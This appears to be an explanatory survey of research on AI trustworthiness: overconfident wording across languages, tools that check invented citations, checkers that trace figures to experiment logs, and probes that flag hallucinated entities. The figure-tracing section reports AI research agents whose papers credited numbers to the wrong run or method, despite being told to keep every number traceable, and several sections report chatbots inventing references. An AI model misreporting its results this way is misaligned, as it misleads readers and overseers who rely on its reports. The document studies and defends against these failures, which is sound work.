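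The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthening phrases 0.82 and weakening phrases −1.86. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to state its answer plainly, without hedges or phrases like "I am certain". Plain statements are hardly neutral, because readers in one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments relied on them 86% of the time, almost as often as on statements with strengthening markers (89%).

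In the human ratings behind the reward model, weakening markers appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengthening markers were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). This suggests that raters marked down uncertainty without rewarding certainty, but the differences are small and don't prove that raters disliked hedging itself. Hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, for example because models hedge more when they know less. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence, since it scored different phrases attached to the same kind of question.

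Overconfident wording can also make people misjudge when to rely on a model, even after its hedges become accurate. Zhou and colleagues had groups of 25 people play a 50-round trivia game in which they chose whether to rely on an AI's answer, then learned whether they had chosen well. When confident wording always went with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people chose correctly 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly only 86% of the time in the last 30, even though the wording then matched the answers perfectly. A group that had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98%. The groups were small and the researchers excluded the weakest fifth of players, but the result suggests that false confidence damages trust more than needless hedging does.

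### Certainty in five languages

Languages differ in how much their speakers hedge, so translating an English phrase list isn't enough. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models 7,494 exam questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, along with examples of confident and uncertain answers. Native-language raters, or classifiers trained on their ratings, then sorted the models' wording into weak, moderate and strong.

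GPT-4o largely followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were weak. In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English and 18% in Mandarin, partly because it was less accurate overall in Mandarin, getting about 24% of all questions wrong, against 19% in English. Across the five languages, 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. For two Llama models the figures were 39% and 49%, and their strongly worded answers were no more accurate than their hedged ones.

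Rathi and colleagues tested whether the extra hedging in Japanese answers protects readers. They showed bilingual people hard geography questions in English and in their other language, along with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedges are so common in Japanese that they convey less doubt. This offset the benefit of the extra hedges, and the risk of over-reliance remained high in every language. A detector that counted hedges would wrongly rate the Japanese answers as safer.

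### Hedges lost between models

Even a well-chosen hedge may not reach the reader if another model summarises the text first. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through 100 chains of 100 relays each and tracked 26 details of the article. At each relay, a fresh copy of Gemini 3 Flash received the text and passed on what it selected as important.

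By the end, the article had shrunk to about 50 words and retained about nine details, always including the name of the city. About half of the hedges were gone after one relay, while facts they had qualified often lasted longer. A budget that was "likely to increase" could become one that would increase. But the article contained only two tracked hedges, and percentages and quotations also disappeared within a few relays, so this experiment shows heavy compression more clearly than any special tendency to drop doubt.

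The researchers' next experiment gives better evidence about certainty. They wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, from very hedged to extremely assertive, and sent each one through 100 chains. The originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point assertiveness scale, but after 100 relays they all scored around 4.4. The hedged texts had become more assertive, as the loss of hedges would suggest, but the assertive texts had become less so.

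Texts that began assertive had an average final score of 4.54, compared with 4.29 for those that began hedged. A detector that reads only the final version could therefore barely tell a guess from a firm finding, however good its word list, and would need to check the original text.

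## Checking whether citations exist and support the claim

A citation lets a checker compare a claim with its source instead of relying on the claim's wording. A full check has five steps: finding the reference, checking whether the cited work exists, matching its authors, title and date against the citation, finding the relevant passage, and judging whether that passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.

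### Following an invented citation

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference in a 2025 paper from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to a 2023 article called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly by Alex Brown and James Wilson. The researchers could find no such article and think a language model made it up. Suppose a chatbot cites it as evidence that a hidden watermark in a program survives when someone rewrites the code.

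The checker first has to find the reference and split it into authors, title, journal and year. This can go wrong because reference styles vary and text extracted from PDFs is often garbled, and a misread title can make a real paper look invented.

Next, the checker tests whether the article exists. CiteVerifier, a tool by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, searches its own past results, then DBLP (an index of computer science papers) and Google Scholar, then the wider web. If it finds nothing, a language model parses the reference again in case the first parse was wrong, and CiteVerifier repeats the search. It finds no match for Brown and Wilson's article, so it flags the citation.

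Matching the details matters when a search finds something similar. Suppose there were a real article by other people called "Adaptive watermarking for source code detection". CiteVerifier compares only titles, based on how many single-character edits turn one into the other. A common formula is

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ characters in the longer title.

Changing "protection" to "detection" takes three edits. The longer title has 48 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/48, or about 0.94. CiteVerifier accepts anything above 0.9, so it would pass the invented citation.

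A tool that also compared authors would catch the mistake. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built one called CiteTracer, which checks each detail separately and labels the citation real, hallucinated or "potential". It uses "potential" for cases it can't settle, such as an author's nickname or a blog post that no academic index lists.

The last two steps need the article's text. Brown and Wilson's article has no text to read, so a good checker would report that it could not check the claim. If a checker searched for the topic instead, it might wrongly accept a real article on watermarking as the source. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, warn that search tools often pick papers because their topics are similar. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" can return a paper that mentions both but found no benefit.

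A real paper can pass the first three steps and still not support the claim. If Claude had cited Illingworth's *Rhyme and reason* with the right year, the reference would have passed, since the paper exists and its authors, title and date would match. But the paper never examines memory, so it does not support the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, give examples of each verdict from the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results:

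| Verdict | Claim in the summary | Content of the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | A direct statement of the same fact |
| Contradicted | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit |
| Not addressed | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | Other ticket sellers, with no mention of AXS |

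The claim about AXS may well be true, but readers can't confirm it from the links.

### Invented references and false alarms

Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for lists of computer science papers and checked the citations with CiteVerifier. Half of the 331,809 citations were invalid. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Hunyuan. The researchers asked for 10 to 30 references at a time, which people rarely do, so these rates may not apply to everyday use.

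The researchers checked 400 of the flagged citations by hand and found that 392 were invalid, a precision of 98%. Precision was only 29% when they used the same tool on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 published papers from AI and security conferences. Of the 2,530 citations it flagged, 739 were invalid, 1,301 were valid, and 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources.

The tool wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 good citations. But only about one published citation in 3,000 was known to be invalid, so the false alarms outnumbered the real errors. Separating the two took 16 research assistants about a month. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which proposes cheap checks for student dissertations, sensibly recommends that a flag should lead to manual review, not automatic rejection.

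CiteVerifier's recall on published papers is unclear. The researchers hand-checked 400 citations that the tool had passed and found no invalid ones, but a sample that small can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, the tool would have missed about 16,000 errors across 2.2 million citations, far more than the 739 they found.

Li and colleagues have better evidence on recall. The CiteTracer tool caught 97.1% of 957 invented citations from papers that two conferences had rejected for containing them. This test included no valid citations, so it didn't measure false alarms. In another test on 2,450 citations, most of which the researchers had altered in known ways, CiteTracer's labels were also about 97% accurate. Errors are much rarer in published papers, so its precision there would probably be lower.

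Asking a chatbot whether a citation is real is no substitute for these tools. Xu, Qiu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid citations to judge, with web search switched on. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. (The citations came from the audit of published papers, so they may have been harder to judge than most.)

Invented references are becoming more common in published work. The share of conference papers with at least one invalid citation rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

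Many other references cite real papers but contain errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that the model gave for orthopaedic guidelines. It found that 7% were invented, 49% had every detail right, and 31% had an error in the title. A checker that compared only titles could mistake some of these real papers for invented ones. *CiteCheck* (2026) therefore separates minor errors in a reference from major fabrications.

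Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025 for their *BMJ Open* study, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. The references had a median completeness score of 40%, with the middle half of scores between 20% and 67%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The score measures completeness, so it does not mean that 60% of the references were invented.

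The health study also reveals little about current chatbots. The researchers tested versions including ChatGPT 3.5, from 2022, and deliberately pushed the chatbots towards bad advice (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*).

More recent models still invent references, despite Illingworth's impression that this has almost stopped. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of invented references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids inventing sources but leaves readers with none to check.

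### Real sources that don't support the claim

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected 7,583 of Google's AI summaries in March and April 2026 and used a language model to split them into 98,020 claims. The same model compared each claim with the cited pages and classified 89% as supported, 7% as not addressed, and 4% as conflicting with at least one source. The credibility of the cited sites had almost no correlation with whether they supported the claims (0.045).

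The researchers checked 100 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated how well the claim was supported. The model had labelled only 20 of the 100 claims as clearly supported, although it gave that label to 85% of all claims. For every 1% of those labels that were wrong, it would have missed about 830 unsupported claims, on top of the 10,816 it found. It also failed to extract about 17% of the facts in a sample of summaries, so it never checked them.

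Other errors could make the summaries look worse than they are. About 14% of the links went to social media and similar sites, and the researchers excluded most of these because they are hard to read automatically. For the 262 pages with paywalls, they used only the visible part, usually the headline and opening paragraphs. A claim supported by a YouTube video or by text behind a paywall could therefore count as "not addressed".

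The failure rate also depends on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's summaries on factual questions and checked whether the linked pages supported each sentence. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 56% of the correct answers written by Gemini 3 lacked full support, up from 37% for Gemini 2. This could be consistent with the 11% failure rate for individual claims. If each claim independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, 56% of seven-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim.

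In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended these checks to "deep research" tools, which search the web and write long reports. They split each report into statements and made two grids, each with a row per statement and a column per source. One grid marks the sources each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that support it, as judged by a language model. In their example, four of an answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%.

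A statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, including those it doesn't cite. In August 2025, 12.5% of relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode were unsupported, compared with 54% from Gemini's, 75% from YouChat's, 90% from Copilot's Think Deeper mode and 97.5% from Perplexity's.

The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, or three to four per report. Yet almost none of the roughly seven relevant statements per report had support. Both results can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

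The judge was only moderately reliable, with a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 checks. The software couldn't open about 15% of the links because of paywalls or missing pages. The researchers left those sources out, so a statement that relied on one of them could look unsupported when "could not check" would be a more accurate label.

Checking every statement against every source is also a lot of work. Reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources, so checking every pair would take roughly 2,600 judgements per report.

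### The references in nine chatbots, and who opens them

Readers could do some of this checking themselves by opening the links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, studied both the references and how people use them. In July 2025 they put 30 questions to nine systems and collected 1,517 references. One researcher rated the references from 1 to 4 on qualities such as accuracy and authority, and the two then agreed on the final scores.

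| System | Average accuracy of references (1–4) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3, Hunyuan-TurboS, Mistral Medium 3 and Perplexity | Between 2.27 and 3.19 |
| Qwen3 | 2.27 |

"Accuracy" here means the source itself is factually correct, so a source could score 4 and still not support the chatbot's claim. The top three scores are also too close to rank the systems, especially since they come mainly from one person's ratings.

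Qwen's references scored lowest for accuracy but second highest for authority (3.22), which measures the expertise behind a source. This may be partly because invented references and dead links automatically got the lowest mark for accuracy, while the researchers judged their authority from whatever details were available. An invented article attributed to a famous journal could therefore score well on authority.

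Ouyang and Narechania then asked 12 students to use all nine systems and judge how accurate the answers were. They did not mention the references to the students. On every system, the students hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references and clicked on fewer still. Hovering and clicking rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

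Twelve students are too few for a reliable comparison between systems. But the low rates fit Ding and colleagues' larger experiment, in which people seldom checked links and even random citations may have raised trust slightly. The students also had more reason to check than most users, since judging accuracy was their task.

### Passages, explanations and coloured underlines

If readers rarely open sources, a tool can show them the evidence next to the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this with 162 people, who judged 15 AI answers about science articles, of which 30% on average were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

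| Evidence shown | Time per correct verdict | Correct verdicts | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | 5.4 |

The shares of wrong answers caught are estimates from the other averages. With 30% of answers wrong,

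correct verdicts − answers accepted = 0.3 × (2 × share of wrong answers caught − 1).

The groups did not differ significantly in their overall share of correct verdicts, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. People who saw explanations accepted nearly every answer, so they did well on right answers and missed most of the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues confirmed that this group was significantly worse at catching errors than either of the others.

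People who saw passages also rejected about 16% of right answers, compared with 2% for people who saw explanations. Suppose an AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and people behave as they did here. They would catch eight errors and reject about 14 right answers with passages, compared with four errors and about two right answers with explanations. Passages are therefore better when missing an error does much more harm than rechecking a right answer.

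The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Explanations might help more if the model were asked to look for faults. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, although its advantage over passages was not statistically significant.

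Coloured underlines are quicker to read than either. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested them with 26 creative professionals who used an AI assistant to develop climate stories. The assistant quoted from research documents, and software underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how closely it matched the source. Clicking a quotation opened the source at the right place. Each person also used a version with numbered citations but no underlines.

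The software marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red, and 79 of these were wrong, a precision of 94%. The researchers did not check the green ones, so recall is unknown. A green underline shows only that the words match the source, not that the quotation supports the claim it is cited for.

Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines, and average hovers per person rose from 3.5 to 21. However, 525 of the 555 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers on the numbered citations fell to about one per person. People opened slightly more source documents (2.6 versus 1.8), but the difference was not significant. Only views of under 30 seconds rose significantly, from about 0.4 to 1.3 per person.

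People also found the task easier with the underlines and felt more successful, but Xu, Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether they caught more errors. Encouragingly, people hovered over each doubtful quotation more often than each green one. They may have used the colours to decide where to look, but the study doesn't show whether they removed the bad quotations.

Rasheed and colleagues propose that research tools should record the evidence for each claim while they write, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. The record would link every important claim to specific passages, including any that contradict it. They suggest judging the record by how many claims have links, whether the linked evidence is sound, whether contradictions are visible, and how much effort an audit takes. They mainly argue for this design and do not show that it helps readers catch errors. With the passages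 stored, a checker could skip much of the searching but would still have to judge whether each passage supports its claim.

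## Tracing figures back to their evidence

Figures should be the easiest claims to check against stored evidence, because software can tell whether two numbers are equal, but a number can appear in the evidence and still be wrong in the sentence. Suppose an AI agent tests two versions of a program and records an accuracy of 81.2% for run A and 78.4% for run B, then writes in its report that run B reached 81.2%. A search of the records for 81.2 would find a match and pass the sentence, while a check that ties each number to its run would catch the error, because 81.2% belongs to run A.

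This error is misattribution, which means presenting a real number from one experiment, metric or run as if it came from another. It differs from fabrication, in which the number has no source.

### Misattributed and missing numbers

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked for both errors in papers written by AI research agents. The papers came from a benchmark that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Into the Unknown*. Nine agents, built on versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, each ran experiments and wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The agents were instructed to make every number traceable to a log entry. Even so, an AI judge found that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check and 85 papers reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

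Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labellers examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Supported by the right result | 158 |
| Found only for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found in the agent's files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. One paper reported the baseline model's score as the proposed method's. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. The other six numbers may not be fabrications, since some came from earlier literature and the agents may have calculated others without saving them.

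However, the 81% may be too high, because the agents' files contained so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have matched by chance, which is how many did. One supposed misattribution was a ratio of 1.57 that matched a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The researchers say that only a few matches were like this, and chance is a less likely explanation when a paper credits a baseline's score to a new method. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but the labels can't be used to determine how common fabrication is.

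In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this problem by comparing each number with the source the agent cited for it. They put 540 questions about company filings to three agents, built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They checked whether each number matched the source and, separately, whether it referred to the right entity, quantity, period, unit and scope.

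In one question, they asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. One firm in the group did hold 256 shares, but the whole group held 2,854,645. Errors like this made up between 68% and 82% of each agent's faulty claims, and between 5% and 15% of all the claims that the researchers scored. (The count includes correct arithmetic that gave the wrong answer. Without those cases, the range is 54% to 72% of faulty claims.)

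### The steps of a figure checker

A checker first has to extract each number along with its unit, subject and date. *MARCH* (2026) has a language model turn every important number into a question that only that number can answer. If an answer says that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025, the question has to mention the exam, the city and the year. In the invented example, the checker would extract 81.2 as the value, per cent as the unit, accuracy as the metric and run B as the subject.

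The checker must then decide which values count as equal. Zhu and colleagues allow half a unit in the last digit, so 81.2 matches anything from 81.15 to 81.25. They double the allowance if the claim includes the word "about". Round numbers are harder to check. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated a difference of 278 but accepted a citation's figure of 300. The paper counts this as the model's mistake, but 278 rounded to the nearest hundred is 300, so a checker needs a rule for how much precision to assume in a round number.

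Some numbers appear in no record because the writer calculated them. If a report gives run A's lead over run B as 2.8 points, a search for 2.8 finds nothing when the record contains only the two scores, 81.2 and 78.4. The checker needs the inputs and the formula to repeat the calculation. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Claude's answer gave ExxonMobil's total debt as $41.71 billion, and its record included the calculation, $4,955 million plus $36,755 million. Without a recorded formula, a checker could try combinations of numbers until one fitted, but in a large file this would probably produce many false matches.

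Next, the checker looks for candidates in the evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues search only result files and logs, because an agent's own prose doesn't show that an experiment produced a number. An early version of their checker also searched copies of the paper, so a number in the paper could have counted as evidence for itself.

Finally, the checker compares everything attached to the number:

| | Report | Record containing 81.2 | Match |
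|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 81.2 | 81.2 | Yes |
| Unit | Per cent | Per cent | Yes |
| Metric | Accuracy | Accuracy | Yes |
| Run | B | A | No |

The sentence fails, and the checker can point to 78.4 as the correct figure for run B.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues use a looser method, which compares the words around the number with the words in the record:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in the claim × words in either).

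The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of ten nearby false values. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the matching record was labelled as that kind of entropy (score 0.38). Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

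The checker would get the invented example wrong under this formula. The claim has the words "run", "B" and "accuracy", while the record has "run", "A" and "accuracy". They share two words out of four, so the score is 2 ÷ √(3 × 4), or about 0.58. Nearby false values such as 81.0 and 81.4 match nothing in the records, so the checker would certify the false sentence. Comparing words works when the wrong record has a very different label, but runs of the same experiment often have nearly identical labels.

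### Errors caught and false alarms

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human labellers had seen and asked it to label the numbers. In the table below, a number counts as flagged if the method did not accept it.

| Method | Unsupported numbers flagged | Supported numbers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the number alone | 3 of 53 | 0 of 158 | 100% | 6% |
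| Word-matching checker | 46 of 53 | 80 of 158 | 37% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 of 53 | about 8 of 158 | about 81% | 64% |

Searching for the number alone was nearly useless. The word-matching checker found most of the errors, but nearly two thirds of its flags were false alarms. It was better at confirming numbers, and 78 of the 85 it accepted were supported. Claude raised far fewer false alarms but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The checker and Claude worked well together. Of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were supported.

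Checking many numbers can also reveal problems that a judge of whole papers misses. The AI judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the word-matching checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge ran only two or three checks on each paper's numbers, and these may have mainly covered headline results. Some of Opus's uncertified numbers were correct, so more than 14% of its numbers were supported.

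Strict comparisons of every field produce false alarms too. When Zhu and colleagues first reviewed a sample of 224 failures, 172 were errors in their scorer. Fixing the scorer raised the share of Claude's claims that referred to the right thing from 70.8% to 93.8%, without changing Claude's answers. Even then, an expert review suggested that about a fifth of the remaining failures on this check were false alarms.

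### Linking numbers to records during writing

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that software should insert values into reports directly from result files, so that agents don't retype them. They did not test this, but Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *ScientistOne*. Their research agent, also called ScientistOne, links every sentence that contains a number to a line in its experiment log. Software compares the number in the sentence with the one in the log, and a language model corrects or removes claims that fail this check.

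In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched their log lines. At most four of the 12 failures were real errors. The others included the "80" in "80GB GPU", which the software had mistaken for a result. The researchers also reran the agents' programs to check the main scores. The scores matched in all 12 of ScientistOne's papers that they could test this way, compared with 5 to 11 out of 12 for four other systems. One of those systems had reported 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79 because it took the higher number from a different experiment.

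These results don't show how much the tags helped, because the systems differed in many other ways. The 98% match rate is also weak evidence against misattribution, because the check accepts differences of up to 5%. In the invented example, 81.2 and 78.4 differ by less than 4%. The false sentence would pass whether its tag pointed to run A's line or run B's, since the check compares only the numbers.

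### Which figures deserve a flag

The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could process contained 14,577 numbers, or about 147 per paper. The checker certified about 23% of results in the held-out test sample. At that rate, flagging every uncertified number would put over 100 flags on the average paper, more than half of them on supported numbers.

The 147 already leaves out whole numbers without a percent sign and numbers with only one significant digit. This removes most years, list numbers and counts, but it would also remove the false answer of 256 shares. A better filter would consider the number's role in the sentence. A year often just identifies a figure, so the checker should use it for matching without flagging it separately. But when someone asks for a birthday, as Kalai and colleagues did, the date is the answer and needs checking. Textbook constants and list numbers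 rarely need a flag. Results, comparisons, prices and doses usually need one if the evidence contradicts them, because a reader may act on them.

A chatbot should also mark a contradiction more prominently than a failure to find evidence. The chatbot in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows figures in blue if they agree with the data and in red if they conflict with it. Figures that the checker could not trace could stay plain. This would keep warnings rare, but readers would need to know that plain figures are unchecked.

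A figure that matches its source can still mislead. *DeepFact* (2026) gives the example of a 50% gain in recall from 0.2%. The gain may be real, but it only brings recall to 0.3%.

### Chats with and without records

Research agents leave unusually complete records, although *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that even a detailed record may not match the steps the agent took. A chatbot can keep similar records when it analyses a file. In an example from Law and colleagues, Gemini's answer includes the figure that 31.3% of an online shop's users abandon their purchase between filling a cart and starting to pay. It isn't clear which users this means. In the researchers' own chatbot, hovering over the figure shows that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in their cart and 36% started to pay, and that 31.3% is the difference. The figure is therefore a share of all these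 visitors, while about 47% of those who had filled a cart gave up.

In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated correct figures as more accurate and incorrect figures as less accurate when they could see these steps than when they had no explanation.

Figures can also be checked against records when a chatbot looks them up in a database. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes that the model tag each number with the database record it came from, so that software can compare the two before the reader sees the answer. The result again depends on how closely the two must match. In a demonstration, a reply gave the Philippines' growth in 2024 as 5.69%, and the software marked it with a warning because the record contained 5.69201612823412 and the rule required an exact match. The rules compare only the number and its unit, so an answer would pass if the model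 gave the Philippine figure as Indonesia's and tagged it with the Philippine record. Solatorio reports no error rates, and the system doesn't yet cover calculated figures.

A chatbot often answers from its training and has no record of where a figure came from. A checker can then look for outside evidence. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a fact-checking competition, gives entrants numerical claims with ten pieces of evidence for each, plus the full collection to search. If a search finds nothing, the figure may still be correct, because the collection may not include the right source.

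The ratio of misattributed to fabricated figures is probably also different when a chatbot answers without documents. A research agent can mix up the many similar results in its folder, but a chatbot with no documents can draw only on its training, so it may invent figures more often.

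## Flagging doubtful claims from inside the model and training it to correct them

A model's internal activity tends to be different when it states facts it has learned than when it makes up details. Anyone who runs the model can measure this activity as the model writes. A small classifier called a probe can use these measurements to flag a doubtful name or date as soon as the model writes it, without needing records to check it against.

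### How a probe works

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

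Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives this token an 82% chance of belonging to a hallucination. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. Researchers find the weights by giving the probe many tokens with known labels and adjusting the weights until the probe's outputs match the labels, without changing the language model.

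### Probes for names, dates and citations

Labelling takes most of the work, because somebody has to find out which parts of an answer are false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. They labelled entities (names, dates, citations and similar details) rather than whole claims, because an entity occupies a few specific tokens and false claims usually contain an invented or misused one. A claim may take a full sentence, so a detector has to wait for the end and then rephrase it, and the rephrased claim no longer lines up with particular tokens.

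Obeso and colleagues asked several open models for answers with as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. They discarded any entity that did not match the answer's text word for word, because Claude occasionally reported errors in sentences the model had not written. They then gave each token in an entity that entity's label.

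This labels some innocent tokens as false. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. The training therefore combines two measures of error:

loss = (1 − ω) × token error + ω × entity error.

The token error compares every token's score with its label. The entity error uses only the highest score within each entity, so the probe does well if it gives "02" a high score and "born in" a low one. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from all the tokens to the highest-scoring token in each entity. An entity's final score is also the highest score among its tokens.

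The labels are decent but noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. The same process labelled the test answers, so the results below measure agreement with Claude's labels, not factual accuracy.

The table compares the probes with three measures of uncertainty on Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity is high when the model chose an improbable token, and entropy is high when probability was spread over many tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much meaning varies across ten sampled continuations. AUC is the chance that a method gives a random hallucinated entity a higher score than a random supported one, so guessing would give 0.5. Recall is the share of hallucinated entities a method flags when it also flags 10% of supported ones.

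| Method | AUC, long answers | Recall, long answers | AUC, trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The probes did much better than perplexity and entropy on long answers. One likely reason is that a model writing a long answer can be unsure how to phrase a fact it is quite sure of, and perplexity and entropy don't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. Asking the models directly whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked poorly on long answers, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68.

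As with other detectors, precision depends on how common errors are. At the threshold in the table, the best probe's precision would be 64% if 20 of an answer's 100 entities were hallucinated, but only 28% if 5 were.

The adapters in the table are small trainable additions to the model's layers, and they can change its answers. On a smaller Llama model, adapters trained only for detection lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty for departing from the original model's output prevented this drop and barely affected detection.

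Some lightly restrained adapters had the odd side effect of making the model add caveats. In one answer about collagen for arthritis, the model cited several studies, then wrote in the reference list that it couldn't find them. That is more honest than inventing the details, but the caveat was still misleading because the model had no way to search for studies in the experiment. Obeso and colleagues describe these cases as anecdotes.

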